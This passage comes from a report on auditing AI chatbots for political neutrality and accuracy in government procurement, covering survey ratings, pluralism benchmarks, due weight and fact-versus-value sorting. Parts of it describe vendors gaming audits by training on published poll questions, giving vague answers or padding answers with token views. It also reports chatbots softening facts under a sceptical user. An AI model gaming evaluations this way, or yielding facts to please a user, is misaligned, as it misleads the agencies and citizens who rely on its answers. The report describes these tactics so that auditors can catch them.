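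Hall makes a similar argument for letting the public rate slant. Anthropic and OpenAI used their own models as graders, which Hall compares to letting students mark their own exams. Hall and colleagues also found that language models' ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings, so a cheaper automated grader can't simply replace the human raters. The public's ratings would have some legitimacy even where experts disagreed, because the agency buying the model works for the public.

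The main practical drawback is cost. To measure the share of voters who see a left-wing slant in an answer to within three percentage points, an auditor needs about 1,070 ratings of that answer:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,070

Covering thirty topics would take about 32,000 ratings, or 8,000 people rating four answers each, and the auditor would have to repeat the survey for every new version of the model. Hall told Harrison that surveys on this scale were too expensive to run regularly. The suggested alternative was to survey small groups from time to time and train a model to predict their ratings, though Hall thought such predictions were not yet accurate. An agency could also accept a wider margin of error, since a margin of six points would require only a quarter as many people.

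### Which voters, and when

Neither Order 14319 nor M-26-04 mentions an electorate. A federal agency would presumably choose the national one, but people use many federal services locally. If the median voter wants a minimum wage of $9 in one state and $15 in another, a chatbot that matches a national median of $12 is three dollars away from both. The problem is worse for vendors, who sell the same model around the world. In the Post's test, ChatGPT's model generated an argument against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to the Gallup polls that Schaul cites. The same answer might match the median in a country that has abolished the death penalty. Tailoring the model to each country would solve this only where there are suitable polls, and *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (2024), a review of comparisons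 between models and public opinion, found that most rely on American surveys.

Even within one country, voters are only part of the public. Pew's panel represents adults, many of whom don't vote, and turnout changes from one election to the next. The median voter in a presidential election may be well to the left or right of the median voter in the midterms two years later, even if nobody's views have changed.

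People change their minds, sometimes because their party has won and its new president has taken up a cause. On a yes-or-no question, a small shift can reverse the required answer. Suppose a poll finds that 51 per cent of voters support a border wall when an agency buys a model, and another finds 49 per cent support six months later. A model that favours the wall matches the median voter in the first poll and contradicts the median voter in the second, although its weights haven't changed. The difference between the polls may not reflect a real shift, since a typical sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points.

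A contract could deal with this by naming the poll and its date, and by leaving out questions on which opinion is almost evenly split. The vendor would then know what it had to match. But people care most about neutrality on the questions left out, and a model that matched an old poll would match voters less well as their opinions changed.

Matching the median voter could also become circular. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's political attitudes. If millions of people consulted models that argued for the median position, some of them would probably move towards it. The models would then closely match public opinion in the next poll, partly because they had influenced it.

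### Whether a model should take a position

A more basic problem is that the survey method rewards a model for having political opinions. Chatbot C passed by arguing for the median minimum wage, which OpenAI's test would mark down. The survey method gives no verdict on a model that only sets out the arguments. Chatbot C would also be a strange choice for an agency. A citizen who asks a government chatbot about immigration has little use for the median voter's opinion, and might reasonably object to the government promoting it.

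Stray and colleagues point out that researchers who compare models with polls don't generally claim that the public's view is neutral. Santurkar and colleagues called OpinionQA a probe and warned developers against optimising for it indiscriminately. They wrote that matching the whole population's views exactly may not be desirable, and that closer agreement with some groups could mean agreeing with racist opinions. Majorities can also be mistaken about facts, in which case the truth-seeking principle requires an answer that would lower a model's score on the median test.

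Perceived slant largely avoids the first problem because readers can judge an answer that takes no position, so it is the better version for procurement. But it still depends on what readers consider normal. Hall acknowledged to Harrison that neutral-sounding answers could reinforce the status quo, and that answers users see as neutral may not be factually correct. Grimmer thought it "way too early" to say what regulation of models' political slant should look like, which is a reason to be cautious about turning the 2025 scores into a pass mark.

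### Matching without being neutral

Polls are attractive because they are open, but this also lets a vendor download Pew's questions and the public's answers and fine-tune a model on them. Researchers have already fine-tuned language models on survey data to predict how opinion is distributed. A model trained to match the polls could give the median answer to every published question and still write slanted briefings, since answering multiple-choice questions and writing briefings are different tasks.

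An auditor can make this harder by using questions that a pollster has asked the public but not yet published. If the model does much better on published questions than on unpublished ones, the vendor has probably trained on the published ones, deliberately or not. The auditor needs enough unpublished questions to tell a real gap from chance, and the eight Swiss votes were far too few. With 200 questions of each kind, a fall in agreement from 90 per cent to 75 per cent would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

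Human raters are harder to train on, but vague answers fool them more easily. The neutrality instruction reduced perceived slant partly by making answers more ambivalent, and a vendor could make them much more so. "This is a complex issue on which thoughtful people disagree, and it deserves careful consideration" would probably seem neutral to voters of both parties on any topic, but it would be useless as an answer. The auditor should therefore ask raters whether the answer helped them, as well as which side it favoured.

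Approval ratings give some idea of how high to set that bar. Stray and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a short paragraph for each side of an issue, followed by a sentence acknowledging the disagreement. Approval of these answers averaged 0.68 on the conservative side and 0.69 on the liberal side, only about 0.06 below what each side gave an answer written entirely from its own perspective. Grok's ordinary answers averaged 0.60 and 0.61, so an audit that measured only the gap between the sides would have scored the two equally.

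As with party balance, an average over topics can hide slants in opposite directions. Grok's small overall gap partly hides such slants. Liberals approved more of its answers on abortion and affirmative action, while conservatives approved more of its answers on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The auditor should measure the distance from neutral on each topic before averaging.

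## Presenting the range of views

A chatbot that matches the median opinion perfectly may never mention what most voters think, because the median is only one point in the spread of opinion. The viewpoint diversity test would detect that omission. Researchers usually call this kind of diversity pluralism.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives one answer that covers every reasonable view. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A *steerable* model can faithfully present whichever view the user requests. A *distributional* model gives one view per answer, and gives each view in proportion to how many people in some population hold it.

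Suppose a poll finds that 25 per cent of Americans want abortion to be legal in all cases, 35 per cent want it legal in most, 28 per cent want it illegal in most and 12 per cent want it illegal in all. An auditor asks a chatbot "Should abortion be legal?" and scores the answer for each form.

| Form | What the auditor does | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Asks once and counts the positions in the answer | The answer omits "illegal in all cases" | 3 of 4 |
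| Steerable | Asks four times, requesting a different position each time | The chatbot argues three faithfully but softens "illegal in all" to "illegal in most" | 3 of 4 |
| Distributional | Asks 100 times and compares the answers with the poll | 5, 90, 5 and 0 answers for the four positions, against 25, 35, 28 and 12 in the poll | 0.45, since 55 answers would have to change |

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a population, such as when testing a survey before paying for real respondents. It would suit a government chatbot poorly, because about one user in eight would learn only that abortion should always be illegal, while another might learn only that it should always be legal. A speechwriter needs steerability, and a party balance test already covers much of that. The Overton form is the most useful for a citizen who asks an open question, and it is the closest to viewpoint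 diversity as an audit would test it.

Whether an AI presents the range of views depends on which views count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count a view if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. An auditor may get a different list of views by judging the evidence than by consulting polls.

### Asking the people who hold each view

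Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let members of the public supply the list of views and judge the answers. They recruited 1,208 Americans, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and chose 60 questions. Fifteen were political questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's 2025 study of perceived slant. The other 45 were broader questions about values, such as "Is piracy theft?"

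For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other people. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one view. A model covered a view if that group rated its answer at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average.

The eight models covered between 35 and 42 per cent of the views, after an adjustment for question difficulty. On the political questions, the range was 22 to 36 per cent. For example, the algorithm found six views on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, and the other seven models covered none.

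These scores are low partly because the list of views is long. On the political questions, the algorithm found between 3 and 19 views, although only about 60 people answered each one. The published figures imply that on gay conversion therapy, at least 11 of the 13 "views" belonged to one person each. DeepSeek V3 covered the two views that together accounted for 82 per cent of participants, but scored 0.15.

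Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also report a weighted score, in which each view counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it. DeepSeek V3's answer on conversion therapy scores 0.82 on this measure. The average over all models and questions was still only 0.48. A model that satisfied just the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better than that, so small groups don't fully explain the low scores. An agency should probably use the weighted score to set a pass mark and the unweighted score to look for signs that a model ignores minority views.

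The models' ranking also depended heavily on the questions. The model o4-mini came first on the political questions but was significantly below average on the others, and DeepSeek V3 did roughly the opposite.

Because human ratings are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict them. They replaced one model's human ratings at a time with predictions, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking. That figure overstates the predictions' accuracy, since each ranking still used human ratings for the seven other models. The rank correlation between the eight predicted scores and the eight human ones is only about 0.26, mostly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in the predictions but second to last in the human ratings. The same method gave Grok 4 a score of 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, and human raters need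 to confirm these scores before anyone relies on them.

Another benchmark, in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), takes its list of views from real discussions instead of a survey. It breaks people's comments into separate claims and measures how many of them a model's answer covers. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), a language model does the checking, so the benchmark lacks OvertonBench's main strength, which is that the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it. Coverage on this benchmark falls when the user reveals a belief. An audit should therefore include users who state their opinion before they ask, since a chatbot might give the full range of views only to people who seem undecided.

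Coverage may also conflict with perceived neutrality. Among the seven models that appear in both studies, those with higher coverage tended to be perceived as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). With so few models, this correlation could easily arise by chance, but the conflict is plausible because vague answers tend to look neutral.

### Political Overton windows

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also used Overton's name in September 2025. Their study compared models' default positions with the extreme ones they would argue for, which is closer to a test of steerability.

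The two researchers used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. For each statement, they had the model write a short essay, first with no role and then in eight extreme roles, such as "Economic Left-Wing Authoritarian". GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each essay as agreeing with the statement, disagreeing, neutral or a refusal. The researchers also classified 248 of the essays themselves, and their labels matched GPT-3.5 Turbo's on the basic direction about 90 per cent of the time. The positions a model reached in the eight roles mark the edges of its window, and its score is the share of the political map that the window covers.

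| Model | Share of the map |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.3% |

The abstract describes 28 models from eight providers, but the results cover 27. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi conclude that DeepSeek's models are the most restrictive and Gemini's the most expansive. This describes the models at the extremes better than it describes each family as a whole. Claude 2.1 had a smaller window than any DeepSeek model, one model listed under DeepSeek reached 53.5 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was well below the middle of the table.

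Most of the models would argue for extreme positions on the libertarian left, but not for authoritarian positions or those of the libertarian right. This matters for a steerability test because a libertarian speechwriter would get less help than a progressive one.

A small window doesn't show why a model's position didn't change. The model may have refused the role, written a neutral essay or failed to follow the instruction, and only some of these reflect a developer's policy. As in a refusal test, an auditor should record these outcomes separately. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the arguments.

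### Due weight

Both measures leave open how much space a view should get within an answer. The simplest rule is equal space, which would give each of the four positions 100 words in a 400-word answer to the abortion question. Space in proportion to the poll would give them 100, 140, 112 and 48 words.

Wikipedia's editors have used another rule, called due weight, for two decades. It requires an article to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. A view that most reliable sources share gets more space than one with a few prominent supporters. A view that only a tiny minority holds may get no mention, except in an article about the view itself. For example, the flat-Earth belief has its own article, but no section of the article on the Earth argues for it.

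Wikipedia weights views by their prominence in published sources, not by their popularity with the public. This protects it from popular mistakes and works well where experts have studied a question. It works less well for abortion policy, where the sources can report what a law would do but can't establish whether it is right. A chatbot that weighted moral positions by how often they appear in academic journals would reflect the opinions of academics.

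Someone also has to decide which sources are reliable. Elon Musk, whose company xAI launched the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia in October 2025, objects to Wikipedia's choice of sources and has called the site "an extension of legacy media propaganda". Wikipedia's editors can argue for weeks about the balance of one article. As Stray and colleagues point out, an AI system has to answer arbitrary questions, most of which nobody has debated in this way.

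### The Grokipedia audit

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, published in July 2026, tested whether Musk's encyclopedia is more neutral than Wikipedia. Its researchers collected 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They had four language models rate each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor".

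The graders used an eight-part definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy. A neutral article had to present significant views proportionally and avoid taking sides, exaggerating fringe views or stating contested claims as facts. It also had to separate facts from opinions, use factual rather than persuasive language, avoid judgemental words and keep an impartial tone.

| Grader | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
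|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

All four graders, including Grok, which writes Grokipedia, rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than Grokipedia's. But the results depended much more on the grader than on the encyclopedia. If a contract required at least half of the articles to be neutral, both encyclopedias would fail with Claude as the grader and pass with any of the others.

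The researchers looked for a political pattern using experts' scores for the politicians' parties on nine dimensions. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia's slightly favoured politicians from parties that support gay rights and immigration, and showed no clear lean on economics. Party ideology explained 22 per cent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6 per cent in Wikipedia's. Because both encyclopedias cover the same people, the difference between them is better evidence of political slant than either set of ratings alone, since a flattering article might just describe an admirable politician.

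Because a definition taken from Wikipedia could favour Wikipedia, the researchers removed it from the instructions and had the graders rate 100 of the pairs again. About 86 per cent of the ratings stayed the same, and only about 4 per cent switched between favourable and unfavourable. This suggests that the definition did not produce the result. It may also mean that the graders mostly apply a notion of neutrality they already have, which they could have learned partly from Wikipedia. No human raters checked the graders' judgments.

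The audit is a limited test of viewpoint diversity because its scale records whether an article favours its subject. An article could omit a significant view of a politician's record and still be rated neutral if its tone was even. To test due weight, auditors would need to list the significant views for each article and measure how much space each one got.

### Choosing the list

Stray and colleagues propose a rule for deciding which views are too marginal to include. If an answer has room for k positions and the population has n people, every like-minded group of at least n ÷ k people should have its position represented. In the abortion example, an answer with room for four positions should represent any group of 25 per cent or more. The 12 per cent who want abortion to be illegal in all cases would be guaranteed a place only if the answer had room for nine positions.

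The rule sensibly makes the threshold depend on the length of the answer, since a longer answer can include the views of smaller groups. But because it selects views by how many people hold them, it would exclude a proposal that a few specialists have worked out carefully and include a slogan with wide support. For an open question about public policy, an agency could use the rule to set the minimum list of views and let the model add others supported by good evidence.

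Support also doesn't settle whether a view is too extreme. Stray and colleagues would generally include any view with enough supporters to make a recognisable controversy, even a dangerous one, because factions shut out of democratic debate are likely to attack democracy itself. They make an exception for cases such as imminent incitement to violence. The obvious objection is that repeating a terrible idea may spread it, and a government chatbot lends it some official standing as well. Much of this risk depends on the wording. "Some Americans want to deport all immigrants, including legal ones" informs the reader, whereas a persuasive paragraph in favour might recruit them. An audit could require the first for every view on the list without requiring the second. (Views that contradict the evidence raise the separate problem of false balance.)

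Whoever writes the list of views can decide the result. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the target depends on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible and how those judges settled their disagreements. A vendor would be tempted to list the views its model already covers. The agency isn't a neutral author either, because it works for an administration with political views. The safest source is a survey in which people describe their views in their own words, provided that the auditor publishes the threshold for inclusion before seeing the results. The sample also has to be large enough. With 60 people per question, as in OvertonBench, a view held by 2 per cent of the public has about a 30 per cent chance of not appearing.

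### One answer or many products

An answer need not contain every view if people can easily find the others elsewhere. Americans don't expect every newspaper to print every opinion, and Fisher and colleagues' "neutrality through diversity" applies the same idea to AI models. OvertonBench provides some support for this approach. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score rose from an average of 0.39 to 0.69, so the models evidently leave out different views. But a user who consulted all eight would still have missed nearly a third of the views.

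Most users are likely to choose a product that agrees with them, and Stray and colleagues' results show why. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for an answer with a paragraph from each side than for one written from their own side. In the same comparison on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. The researchers would rather have one source that everybody trusts than several that opposing camps trust separately.

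In federal purchasing, each product should make the range of views available, though not in every answer. The Unbiased AI Principles apply to each model an agency buys, and someone using a benefits office's chatbot can't switch to a competitor's. An auditor can ask open questions to test whether the product covers the range, and request particular views to test whether it can be steered.

### Padding and token mentions

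A vendor can raise a coverage score cheaply by making answers longer. Suppose a chatbot replies to the abortion question with 40 positions, including the four on the auditor's list. Its coverage is perfect, but a reader would struggle to find the positions that matter. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends pairing coverage with a second score:

validity = views presented that are on the list ÷ all views presented

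The 40-position answer has a validity of 4 ÷ 40, or 0.1, so it would fail any reasonable minimum.

Validity doesn't detect token mentions. A chatbot could spend 370 words on the case for legal abortion in most cases and ten words on each of the other three positions. Its answer would include all four positions on the list and no others, so it would score perfectly on both coverage and validity. Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives has a related weakness, since a model can acknowledge the other side without explaining it.

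The ratings in OvertonBench are harder to game in this way. People who oppose abortion would hardly feel "mostly represented" by "Others object on moral grounds." But those ratings don't penalize length, and Stray and colleagues note that the score can only improve as an answer includes more perspectives. A vendor can also train for coverage directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even a single small model can learn to produce many perspectives. An auditor should therefore set a word limit close to the length of the answers the agency's users normally get, and have people who hold each view rate answers within that limit.

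## Where balance conflicts with factual accuracy

A chatbot that presents every view with enough supporters will sometimes present a false one. Order 14319 requires both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality but has no rule for cases where they conflict. As worded, the two principles seldom conflict, because a model that states a fact one party dislikes isn't manipulating its answer in favour of a dogma. The conflict comes mostly from neutrality tests, where the same model could lose points for writing a better essay for the side with the evidence, disagreeing with a mistaken majority, or leaving out a view that millions of people hold.

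### Four kinds of question

An auditor can avoid much of this conflict by sorting the questions before testing anything.

| Kind of question | Example | What a truthful answer contains | What to check for neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Has human activity caused most of the warming since 1950? | "Yes", with the evidence | Whether every user gets the same answer |
| Disputed evidence | How many jobs would a $15 minimum wage cost? | The range of estimates and why they differ | Whether the best studies on each side appear |
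| Value disagreement | Should abortion be legal? | An accurate account of the positions | Balance, refusals and range of views |
| Mixture of fact and value | Should the government spend more on school meals? | The facts about hunger and costs | Balance on the value part only |

Truth-seeking and neutrality do not conflict on value disagreements, since no evidence could settle them. They also do not conflict where the evidence is disputed, because truth-seeking requires a model to admit uncertainty. When a question mixes facts and values, the two have to be separated. For example, two people can accept the same figure for child hunger and still disagree about whether feeding children is the government's job.

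Balance misleads when the facts are settled, and a fair test needs settled facts that are awkward for each party. Many on the American right find the human cause of recent warming awkward. An example for the left is that, on an average day, fewer than 1 per cent of US households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026), which presents a study by the research group Just Facts, gives the Agriculture Department's figure as 0.19 per cent and says politicians and media outlets have vastly overstated it. The question has a factual answer, but the auditor has to specify the period because the share over a whole year would be higher.

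False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of the ways news can mislead, traces it to journalists' well-intentioned habit of giving both sides and letting readers decide, which works for matters of opinion but not for matters of fact. The catalogue also cites research in which false claims swayed readers despite an accompanying fact-check. A viewpoint diversity test that rewards a model every time it mentions a popular falsehood could therefore do some harm, even if the model labels it as false.

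Chatbots might give falsely balanced answers to please a doubtful user. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this on three small open models, with questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. None of them gave falsely balanced answers when a user expressed doubt in a single message. Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus on climate change when the user was strongly sceptical. With vaccines, however, the same model's corrections of myths became slightly weaker. Its statements of climate fact also weakened over a five-turn conversation in which the user grew steadily more sceptical, which a test of single questions would miss. Doubt about all three subjects is now more common on the American right, so an even-handed audit would also include users who doubt facts that are unwelcome on the left.

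### Deciding what belongs in the neutrality test

Cheon kept value-laden questions out of the main results. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for AI in the German public sector, goes further and doesn't score models' closeness to political parties at all, partly because earlier research found that such scores change with the wording and language of the prompt. It tests answers against the values of the German constitution instead. This gives a public agency a standard it is already bound to uphold, but an American version would soon run into disputes about what the Constitution requires on guns or affirmative action.

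An auditor who tests for partisan neutrality must decide which questions are matters of fact and which are matters of opinion, and that decision can affect the result more than the model's behaviour does. Suppose a model answers 100 political questions, of which the auditor classes 40 as fact and 60 as opinion. Answers to the factual questions pass if they are correct, and answers to the opinion questions pass if they favour neither side. The auditor requires a pass rate of 90 per cent in each category.

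| Sorting | Facts correct | Opinions balanced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 of 40 (95%) | 57 of 60 (95%) | Pass |
| Ten facts reclassified as opinion | 28 of 30 (93%) | 57 of 70 (81%) | Fail |
| Ten opinions reclassified as fact | 38 of 50 (76%) | 47 of 50 (94%) | Fail |

The model's answers are identical in all three rows. In the middle row, the auditor has reclassified ten facts that the model stated correctly, so stating them plainly now counts as taking a side. In the bottom row, the auditor has reclassified ten questions on which the model gave both sides, and now expects a definite answer. The choice of items also determines the direction of the apparent bias. The audit would show a lean to the left if the ten reclassified facts all resembled the one about warming, and to the right if they all resembled the one about hunger.

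A model's measured political lean depends on which questions an audit asks, even when nobody disputes which of them are factual. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, models agreed most with left-wing Swiss parties on a voting-advice questionnaire, but most with centrist parties on actual referendum proposals.

The vendor shouldn't decide which questions are factual and which are about values, because it could call its most lopsided answers facts. It would be better for a panel from both parties to classify each question and for the auditor to publish the list before testing. Panellists could say what evidence would change their answer to a question. If they can't name any, the question is probably about values. The auditor should then recalculate the scores with the disputed questions moved to the other category, and report any model whose result depends on how they are classified.

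### Truthfulness training and political lean

If accuracy pushed models to one political side, sorting would not fully remove the conflict. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for such an effect in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training so that it learns to give higher-scoring answers. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, after removing the few political items. They then had these models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, and the gap usually grew with model size.

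The results by topic don't fit well with the explanation that the facts favour the left. In the published regression, the preference for left-leaning statements was about three and a half times as strong on labour unions as on climate change, where there is far more scientific evidence. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues also considered whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely share a style. A simple model based only on short runs of words showed a similar lean on one of the four collections, but not on the others. The cause of the lean remains unknown. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements, which may have affected the result. A lean in a reward model may also differ from the lean in the finished chatbot.

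Later work supports parts of this finding without repeating the experiment. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Means Left* that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice questionnaire. But large models differ from small ones in many ways besides truthfulness. *IssueBench* (2025), a benchmark for bias in writing assistance, cites the 2024 result as a sign that training models toward goals almost everyone accepts can make them lean to one side on contested issues.

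There is also evidence that accuracy and bias can change independently. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) had models judge whether social media posts were true, changing only the job of the person posting. Two of the models came from the same Llama base, one with Meta's post-training and the other with Tülu-3, an openly published recipe. Both became better at telling true claims from false ones, but only the Tülu-3 model became more doubtful of people with lower-status jobs, and the effect was under one percentage point.

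An auditor could borrow the design of the experiment about jobs and swap the speaker's party. "Unemployment fell last year" is equally true whether a Democrat or a Republican posts it, so any change in the model's verdict is bias. The auditor doesn't need a theory of balance to run this test, and a model can pass it without becoming less accurate.

### Accuracy on politically coded facts

In 2026, Just Facts tested paid versions of four chatbots with 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to elicit a falsehood popular on one political side.

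| Chatbot | Correct where the tempting falsehood is right-wing | Correct where it is left-wing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The percentages and the reported total of 74 wrong answers imply that 67 questions targeted left-wing falsehoods and 33 targeted right-wing ones, so a single question in the smaller group changes that group's percentage by three points. Just Facts also wrote the questions and the answer key, and did not show that the two groups were equally hard. A politically balanced sample of people could answer both sets first to show whether one was harder. The study is still a useful model for audits because it includes falsehoods from both sides, and Issues & Insights reports that Just Facts fixed its analysis plan before questioning the chatbots.

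A test made up entirely of false claims also can't distinguish a model that recognizes falsehoods from one that tends to reject any claim. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) asked models about German politics, including questions with a false assumption built in. The GPT model rejected misinformation about the far-right AfD more strongly than misinformation about other parties, even on subjects where its knowledge was weak. It may therefore tend to reject claims about the AfD whether or not they are true. An auditor can check for this by including true claims about each party.

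The slant of a model's sources is a separate issue. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested two fact-checking bots, one restricted to left-leaning websites and the other to right-leaning ones. Both labelled most headlines correctly, though the right-leaning bot was slightly less accurate. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that nearly 99 per cent of the sources models cited were rated generally credible, but the mix leaned left. An audit that scored sources for balance would penalise these models even though they cited reliable pages.

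A combined score doesn't show whether a chatbot's answers failed on accuracy or on balance. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a test by the company Forum AI in which 90 per cent of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error, so over half of the answers apparently failed on bias or sources alone. An agency would need the three results separately to know what to fix.

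### Three positions and a vaccine trial

People disagree about what should happen when a true answer looks partisan. Some want accuracy to take priority, others think experts are too political to say what is accurate, and others want the model to report both the evidence and the dispute. In one follow-up question, Just Facts asked whether the total death rate in the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines was higher among people who got the vaccine or the placebo. This question is a good test of all three views.

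The correct answer is "about the same". Deaths were 13 per cent more frequent in the vaccine group, but the rate was about 0.1 per cent in both groups and the difference was not statistically significant. Claude answered "vaccine", then added that "overwhelming real-world evidence" had later reversed the finding. Just Facts objected that observational studies can't reverse a randomised trial's finding, and Claude conceded.

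Just Facts also said it was a half-truth for Claude to call the trials "underpowered", or too small to detect such a difference. The arithmetic supports Claude. By the formula given earlier for refusal rates, detecting a 13 per cent difference in an event this rare would take about a million people in each group, and the two trials together had fewer than 40,000 in each. They were therefore very unlikely to show an effect on total deaths in either direction. Specialists overwhelmingly accept that the vaccines saved lives on the basis of other evidence, including the trials' results on COVID-19 itself and studies of whole populations.

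Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that accuracy should take priority over balance, because a model that gave fringe claims equal weight would seem more neutral but be less honest. That is right about settled facts, and it rules out Claude's first answer in the vaccine case, but it doesn't determine how much context to add. "About the same" is true, but a reader could take it to mean that the vaccines don't work. Hagendorff's larger claim, that honest and harmless models must lean left, is weaker. Honesty also requires a model to correct the left about child hunger, and much of the claim depends on putting harm avoidance and fairness above loyalty or authority, a choice of values that fact-checking can't settle.

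The opposing view is that experts themselves lean left, so their consensus can't be used to decide which answers are correct. There is an imbalance to explain. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1.67 million fact-checking requests that users of the social network X sent to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity. They found that both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, though the two agreed on only 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had rated.

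However, a standard applied evenly can still produce uneven results. The Oxford Internet Institute reported that Mosleh, Yang and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that conservatives' higher rate of suspension from social media could result from sharing more misinformation. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* notes that the pattern held even when all-Republican panels judged which websites were untrustworthy, so experts' politics can't explain it. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found a similar imbalance using the judgments of ordinary X users.

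For many facts, an auditor can therefore answer the worry about experts by having people from both parties check the answer key. This works less well for the vaccine trials. Anyone can confirm the death counts, but few people can judge whether a trial was large enough, so the auditor would need statisticians, whatever their politics.

Reporting the evidence and the dispute works best in this case. A good answer would give the death rates, explain that the trials were too small to settle the matter, describe the other evidence and which side it favours overall, and mention that some critics trust only randomised trials. This resembles the pluralism that Fisher and colleagues propose, except that the answer must also state how strong the evidence is on each side to avoid false balance. If the question were whether humans are causing global warming, the same approach would produce a clear "yes"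 and perhaps a sentence noting that part of the public disagrees.

Tone matters too, because an accurate answer does little good if readers dismiss it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased. A correction can be just as accurate without scorn for the people who believed the falsehood.

### "Objectivity" in GSA's final clause

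GSA's June draft required both neutrality and accuracy, as the law firm Venable (2026) noted. The October clause keeps accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity but drops most of the neutrality duty. This largely resolves the conflict for settled facts, since a contractor whose model gives the accepted answer on warming or hunger no longer has a separate neutrality duty to meet. GSA had already removed another conflict by dropping its ban on policy-based refusals. The law firm Baker Botts had pointed out that developers make models decline some questions because the models can't answer them reliably, so the ban could have forced contractors to supply untruthful answers.

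For the other kinds of question, the conflict now depends on how "objectivity" is interpreted. An answer can be accurate and still one-sided. A model could describe five sound studies in which a higher minimum wage reduced employment and leave out five equally sound ones in which it didn't. "Objectivity" is the word in the clause that most plainly forbids this, so the clause needs it. But an official could also take it to mean that an answer must not favour either party, which would bring back the neutrality duty and the pressure towards false balance.

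The clause, as Will quotes it, also covers only "user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". A request for the model's opinion on abortion arguably seeks neither. If the model volunteered such an opinion while answering a factual question, the government's tests for "unsolicited ideological content" would probably cover it.

An agency could make "objectivity" measurable by defining it in the contract. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) offers one narrow definition, that a model should give the same facts to users from different demographic groups. The agency could add that a model's verdict on a claim must not depend on the party of the person making it, and that a summary of disputed research must include the strongest studies on each side. None of these requirements would penalise a model for stating a settled fact.

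## Whether a score holds outside the test

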